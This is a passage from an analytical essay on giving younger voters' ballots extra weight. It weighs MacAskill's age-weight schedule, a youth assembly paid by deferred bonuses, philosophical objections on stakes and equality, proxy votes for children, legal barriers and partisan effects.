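If governments spend far less than this, something must explain the neglect, and MacAskill finds short-sighted politics a plausible explanation.

However, the calculation is a weak argument for age weights. It implies that every citizen has reason to pay $3,000, whatever their age. If the amount instead depended on remaining life expectancy, and $3,000 were right for a 40-year-old, a 70-year-old would still have reason to pay about $1,200. Older voters should want much more protection than governments provide, even if they care only about themselves, so having fewer years left can't be the main explanation for the neglect. They have an especially strong reason to want protection from pandemics, since COVID-19 mostly killed older people.

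Polls on AI from 2026 give mixed evidence about whether younger voters would be more careful. Young Americans are more pessimistic about AI than older ones. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in February and March 53% of people aged 18 to 29 expected AI's impact to be negative, compared with 47% of those aged 30 to 49, 36% of those aged 50 to 64 and 32% of those over 65. The 11-point gap between the two middle groups is the closest to MacAskill's comparison, and it favours his view. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 adults, found a similar pattern in views of the next 20 years, with young adults more sceptical and older adults more unsure.

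Pessimistic people don't necessarily want AI to slow down. In a YouGov (2026) poll at the end of May, 65% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly, including majorities in every age group. But 28% of adults under 45 thought the pace was about right, compared with 18% of older adults. Giving younger voters extra weight would slightly help those content with the current pace on this question.

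Young people's fears are also largely about work. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found Generation Z the most pessimistic about jobs. An earlier YouGov poll in May found young adults more worried about losing jobs they depend on, but also more likely to expect economic gains that benefit everyone. John's objection to the Swiss evidence applies here too, because someone who fears for their job next year may not be thinking about catastrophe. Opinions are also changing quickly. Gallup (2026) found that the share of 18-to-29-year-olds who think AI does more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026.

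Voters who expect a catastrophe rarely base their vote on it. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Changing the median voter's age would do little about this.

Age weights also make more sense for dangers 20 or 30 years away, such as biological weapons that nobody can yet build, than for imminent ones. If dangerous AI arrives within a few years, most voters of every age can expect to be alive for it. Even the average 80-year-old American has about nine years left. Young people would still lose more, since removing a 0.1% risk of dying soon gives a 20-year-old about 22 more days of expected life and a 70-year-old about six. But older voters could no longer dismiss the problem as one that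 will arrive after they die, which is the attitude age weights are supposed to counteract.

Giving younger voters more weight could also create risks. One reader of MacAskill's post pointed to research linking war to populations with many young men, and thought that more war could easily outweigh any benefit from the weights. The reader admitted that the research does not show that young men vote for war.

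### A youth assembly judged 30 years later

John's alternative relies on young people having longer to live, without assuming that they are more far-sighted. He proposes a permanent assembly of randomly selected citizens under 40, or perhaps younger, who would consult experts and advise the government. It adapts the futures assembly that he and MacAskill recommended in 2021 by adding a pension bonus. Thirty years after an assembly sits, a later one would judge how well the earlier assembly's decisions had served future people and set its members' bonuses accordingly. A 30-year-old member would collect the bonus at 60, whereas a 70-year-old would probably not live to collect it.

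A single round of judgement gives members a reason to look 30 years ahead. John extends the horizon by making the judges face the same incentive:

1. The assembly of 2030 knows that the assembly of 2060 will set its bonuses, so it tries to make decisions that the 2060 members will approve of.
2. The 2060 members know that the assembly of 2090 will judge them, partly on how well they judged their predecessors. They therefore have a reason to reward the decisions of 2030 that people in 2090 will value.
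3. The 2030 members can foresee this, so they have a reason to care about opinion in 2090 as well.

Each further round extends the chain by another 30 years. The chain works only if members at every stage expect the next assembly to exist, judge carefully and have money to pay. Jacobs and Matthews found that many people do not trust governments to keep promises over decades, and a bonus due in 30 years is such a promise. The bonus would also have to be large, because at a discount rate of 3% a year, $100,000 paid in 30 years is worth about $41,000 today. Members might also try to guess their successors' tastes instead of working out what would benefit later generations.

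John thinks the explicit task of representing the future might motivate members even without the bonuses. In a Japanese survey he cites, a sizeable minority of parents chose a different party when researchers asked them to vote on behalf of their children. He also hopes discussion would give members a shared identity as young people, though he calls this more speculative. He wants experiments on both the bonuses and group discussion.

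The assembly would have no power to block laws, but Parliament would have to read its advice and respond. John relies on good pay, publicity and expert support to make that advice hard to ignore. He rejects stronger powers because governments have tended to abolish bodies for future generations that had too much formal power.

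## Judging whether unequal votes are fair and could be adopted

### Equal voting power over a lifetime

MacAskill's claim that age weights give everyone equal lifetime voting power can be checked using his table. Each total below is the sum of a person's weights for every year in which they can vote.

| Ages at which the person can vote | Total with equal votes | Total with MacAskill's weights |
|---|---|---|
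| 18 to 87 | 70 | 220 |
| 18 to 37 | 20 (29% of the longest-lived voter's) | 110 (50%) |
| 48 to 87 | 40 (57%) | 70 (32%) |

Age weighting raises the lifetime voting power of people who die young from 29% of a long-lived person's to 50%, but it is still equal only among people who live equally long. The weights disadvantage people who become citizens late, because they miss the years when their votes would have counted most. For someone naturalised at 48, lifetime voting power falls from 57% of a lifelong citizen's to 32%.

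Anyone already an adult when the scheme starts has the same problem. To compare votes before and after adoption, suppose that everyone lives to 87 and always votes, with equal numbers of people at every age. The average weight is then 220 ÷ 70, or about 3.1, so a 68-year-old's single vote is worth about a third of an average vote. If votes were always equal, everyone would have a lifetime total of 70 average votes.

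| Age when the weights begin | Lifetime total in average votes |
|---|---|
| 18 | 70 |
| 28 | 61 |
| 38 | 55 |
| 48 | 52 |
| 58 | 53 |
| 68 | 56 |
| 78 | 63 |

People around 50 lose the most, about a quarter of their lifetime voting power. Even a 28-year-old loses overall, despite having extra influence for the next 20 years, because their vote will count for less in old age and they never had the extra weight given to the youngest voters.

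Equality over a lifetime is also a weak test of democracy. Poama and Volacu (2023) object in *Too old to vote?* that undemocratic institutions could pass it as long as people took turns in the unequal positions. A country where only people under 40 could vote would pass if everyone lived past 40. MacAskill's scheme never takes the vote away completely, but lifetime equality alone doesn't explain why that matters.

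### Do the young have more at stake?

In *Should We Increase Young People's Voting Power?*, the philosopher Kim Angell (2024) defends age weights without claiming that they would produce better policy. He starts from the proportional version of the all-affected principle, which he thinks is supported by both respect for persons and their autonomy. The usual objection is that everyone has about the same stake in a general election. On this view, a parliament's decisions taken together affect modern citizens about equally, because they depend on the same economy, laws and public services.

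Angell accepts that citizens' interests are linked in this way, but says their stakes would be equal only if they all lived equally long under the decisions being made. Some voters will die before the next election. That alone would justify giving less weight only to the votes of people close to death, so he adds that one parliament's choices limit what later parliaments can do. Britain's departure from the European Union, for example, affects policy in almost every area for decades. Each election matters more to people who will live through many later ones, so stakes fall gradually with age.

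He leaves open how fast the weights should fall with age, because that depends on how long decisions last. If an election's effects halved every ten years, someone with 50 years left to live would have only 1.5 times the stake of someone with 15, compared with 3.3 times if the effects never faded. Möckli's mild schedule gives a 30-year-old almost exactly 1.5 times the weight of a 70-year-old, while MacAskill's gives five times.

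The difference in stakes also shrinks if people have interests in what happens after they die. Bengtson and Albertsen (2023) take this possibility seriously in *The Voting Rights of Senior Citizens*. Angell doubts that later events can harm someone already dead, since the harm would seem to work backwards in time. Longtermists may find this reply awkward. If caring about the distant future gives a person a stake in it, an 80-year-old can have as large a stake as a 20-year-old.

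Angell also tries to combine falling weights with equal lifetime voting power. In his example, Art and Bart are born at the same time, but Art lives through five elections and Bart through four. Each has 100 votes to use over his lifetime.

| Election | Art's votes | Bart's votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3 | 40 |
| 2 | 26.7 | 30 |
| 3 | 20 | 20 |
| 4 | 13.3 | 10 |
| 5 | 6.7 | – |

Art's and Bart's votes both lose weight with age, and each man's votes total 100, which equal votes at each election could not achieve. But Bart has more power than Art in the first election, even though Art will live with the result for longer. Equal totals therefore conflict with giving more voting power to people with more at stake, and Angell notes that some supporters of the all-affected principle reject equal totals for this reason.

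Officials would also need to know in advance when each man would die. If they used group averages instead, men would start with heavier votes than women, because they die younger. Weighting by years left gives men lighter votes than women of the same age.

### Objections to setting votes by age

Poama and Volacu accept for the sake of argument that people with more at stake should have more voting power, but doubt that anyone could measure those stakes for each election. In elections for the Netherlands' regional water boards, voters of every age have the same interest in clean and safe water. A referendum on cutting pensions could affect older people considerably, while one on teaching Latin to all children might hardly affect them. For the many votes between these cases, there is no agreed way to calculate how much each person has at stake.

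Angell replies that weights needn't match people's real stakes perfectly, only more closely than equal votes usually do. This is a good defence of mild weights but a poor one of steep weights. If a 30-year-old has 1.5 times the stake of a 70-year-old, equal votes are wrong by a factor of 1.5, while MacAskill's five-to-one ratio is wrong by a factor of more than three.

Poama and Volacu add that consistency would also require weights for sex, income and education. Using the national average for everyone, as Hughes proposes, would give women less weight than their longer lives justify, and Poama and Volacu think making exceptions for particular groups would be arbitrary.

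Angell would accept other measures if they tracked stakes well. Poor people, for instance, depend more on public schools and hospitals because they can't afford private ones. Since wealth tends to grow with age, he expects that giving poorer people's votes more weight would further favour the young. That would make the scheme more consistent, but officials would have to assess people's finances before deciding how much their votes counted.

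Poama and Volacu also suggest that older people might sometimes deserve heavier votes, because they have fewer elections left than young people in which to try to reverse a result they opposed. Bengtson and Albertsen reply that this argument leaves out the elections in which older people have already voted.

Angell rejects a related proposal to give people's votes extra weight in their last election. He imagines Cart, who is just like Art except that he dies a few weeks after the following election. Both men live through the whole current parliament, so it would be odd to give Art's vote extra weight now, because this is his last election, and make Cart wait for an election that will hardly affect him.

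Despite their doubts, Poama and Volacu think Möckli's schedule would suit a country best if it used weights. The schedule avoids sudden drops, and they would stop the decline at one vote. A 65-year-old's vote would count for about 10% more than a 75-year-old's, whereas under MacAskill's weights the 65-year-old's would count for twice as much. The slow decline also takes less away from people in groups with short life expectancy.

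### Self-respect and equal standing

Gosseries (2022) examines two arguments for giving older people's votes less weight in *Should Old Age Votes be Granted Less Weight?* and finds neither conclusive. According to Angell, his central objection is that giving their votes less weight threatens old people's self-respect.

Angell answers that equal votes may damage young people's self-respect by giving them no more power than people with much less at stake. He adds that governments could teach voters that having a vote that counts for less doesn't make someone worth less. He concedes that the harm to older people could outweigh his argument if it proved severe and impossible to prevent. He gives no evidence about how either group would feel.

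Some philosophers value democracy because it lets people relate to each other as equals, and think this requires equal votes. Bengtson and Albertsen disagree. They repeat an example from Bengtson's earlier work, in which someone gives their only candy bar to a diabetic with low blood sugar instead of a healthy child. Nobody would conclude from this that the healthy child matters less. They also point out that younger people have little reason to look down on older voters, since they can expect to be in the same position one day.

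That reassures people who pass through the whole schedule, but the first generation of older voters would get the lighter votes without having had the heavier ones. Bengtson and Albertsen also distinguish whether lighter votes should cause stigma from whether they would. They conclude that the answer depends on how people in a particular society treat each other, and that equal relations might sometimes call for giving older people heavier votes.

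### Compulsory voting and votes for children

Klemperer thinks countries can reduce the power of older voters without giving up equal votes. The polling firm Ipsos estimated that people over 65 were almost twice as likely to vote as people under 25 in Britain's 2024 election. Compulsory voting, which Belgium introduced in 1893 and Australia also uses, largely removes this gap.

Klemperer compares Moyn's weighted votes to past plural voting. Britain gave extra votes to graduates and some business owners until 1950. Before the First World War, Belgium gave voters up to two extra votes for wealth, education or being the head of a family. The Belgian system was a compromise meant to limit the power of organised labour when all men got the vote.

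Comparing age-weighted voting to extra votes for graduates and business owners is only partly fair, because everyone who lives long enough passes through every age, while most people never became either. Compulsory voting would do much less than MacAskill wants, since equal turnout across ages would lower the effective median voter's age in the United States only to 49, not 40.

*Give Young Adults the Vote*, by the Harvard law professor Nicholas Stephanopoulos (2025), makes a proposal that would have a much larger effect. It would transfer children's votes to citizens aged 18 to 29 in the same small area. If an area had 150 children and 100 young adults, each young adult would cast 2.5 votes, one of their own and 1.5 for the children. The national average would be about 2.7 votes per young adult. With equal turnout, the effective median voter would be 38, the age of the median citizen, because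 the children and the young adults who receive their votes are all younger than that. MacAskill's weights would produce almost the same median, 37, under the same assumption.

Stephanopoulos prefers this to Demeny voting because children's political views are closer to young adults' than to their parents'. In 2018 surveys, 70% of teenagers wanted the government to do more to solve problems, compared with 64% of the youngest adult generation and 53% of the generation that included the typical parent. He also cites an experiment in which parents of children under voting age chose to give less money to causes such as education and the environment when they had proxy votes than when they didn't, which is evidence against relying on parents to protect long-term interests.

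The UCLA law professor Joseph Fishkin (2025), in *It Takes a Village . . . But Let the Teenagers Vote*, objects to parents' proxy votes because they treat voting as a way to protect one child's interests. In his view, voting is how a community makes decisions together, and citizens have a duty to vote for what they think is best for everyone. He argues that knowing your own child well doesn't entitle you to more say over how everyone should live. He imagines a teenager who campaigns for a cause, only for her parents to use her vote against it. Giving the proxy votes to young adults instead would avoid disputes within families, but strangers could still cast her vote against her wishes.

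Fishkin would lower the voting age to 14 instead. He cites research suggesting that teenagers know about as much about politics as slightly older voters, and thinks high schools could use elections to teach civics.

His objection also applies to age weights. If people should vote for the common good, having more years left to live is no reason to have more votes. Supporters can reply that people who will live longest under a decision deserve more control over it, whatever their motives. But the more voters follow Fishkin's ideal, the less reason there is to expect extra weight for the young to make policy more long-term.

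### Legal barriers

Article 25 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty adopted in 1966, gives citizens the right to vote in elections by "universal and equal suffrage". In 1996 the Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, said that one elector's vote should be equal to another's. Age-weighted votes would conflict with that interpretation. Many national constitutions contain a similar guarantee. Germany's requires elections to be equal, and Italy's requires the vote to be personal and equal.

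Some votes already count more than others in existing elections. Gosseries notes that in 2019 each Maltese member of the European Parliament represented about 80,000 people and each German member more than 850,000, so a Maltese vote had over ten times the effect of a German one. Courts and treaties often accept differences between districts, but those differences don't make two neighbours' votes count differently because of their ages, as age weighting would.

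Age-weighted voting would face several barriers in the United States. Fishkin argues that giving parents extra votes because they have a greater investment in the future would violate the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Supporters of age weights give much the same reason for favouring the young. In 1969 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let only property owners and parents of schoolchildren vote in certain school board elections, so the claim that some voters had a special stake did not justify excluding others.

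The Twenty-Sixth Amendment also forbids governments to deny or abridge the right to vote because of age. Stephanopoulos thinks his scheme would be lawful because young adults would be casting votes that belong to children, and nobody would get extra votes of their own. This defence doesn't cover open age weights, so they would almost certainly need a constitutional amendment, which requires approval by two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states.

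### Partisan effects and the transition

Parties would judge the scheme by who gains from it. The Week's *When should a young person's vote count for more* (2024) cites a calculation that age weights would have reversed Britain's vote to leave the European Union, in which 71% of people under 25 voted to remain and 64% of people over 65 voted to leave.

Age-weighted voting would currently benefit Democrats in the United States. Joe Biden won 67% of voters under 30 in 2020, 61% of those aged 30 to 44 and 47% of those aged 45 to 64, according to survey data that Stephanopoulos cites. If people over 65 voted like the last group and turnout followed the pattern assumed earlier, MacAskill's weights would have raised Biden's share by about four points and widened his lead by about eight, more than the popular-vote margin in most recent presidential elections.

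The advantage doesn't always go to the same party. MacAskill cites 1994 figures in which the youngest adults leaned Republican by 47% to 42% and the oldest generation leaned Democratic by 49% to 42%. Stephanopoulos adds that people who came of age under Eisenhower, in the 1970s or under Reagan have mostly leaned Republican throughout their voting lives. But every group that has reached voting age since the 1990s has leaned Democratic, so Republicans have little reason to accept a sure loss now for a possible gain decades later.

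MacAskill thinks people might still give up power voluntarily, as they did when they extended the vote to others. He suggests phasing in the weights so that nobody has less voting power at any time than they would otherwise have had. This is possible only if voting power means the number of votes a person casts. If it means a share of the total, a larger share for some people at any election means a smaller one for others.

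A phase-in could still spread the loss. Existing voters could keep the average weight of about 3.1 for life, while people who turn 18 after adoption go through the full schedule from six votes to one. On the simple assumptions used earlier, an existing voter's share would never fall more than about 20% below an equal share. If the full weights applied immediately, a 68-year-old would lose two-thirds of their share. The drawback is that nobody's weight would reach one for 50 years.

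He also suggests adopting the weights now but starting them in 20 years, "exploiting time biases", so that older people would have little to lose by supporting them. Someone who is 68 at adoption would probably lose nothing, but a 48-year-old would lose about a fifth of their lifetime voting power. People around 28 at adoption would lose the most, about a quarter, because they would be 48 when the weights began.
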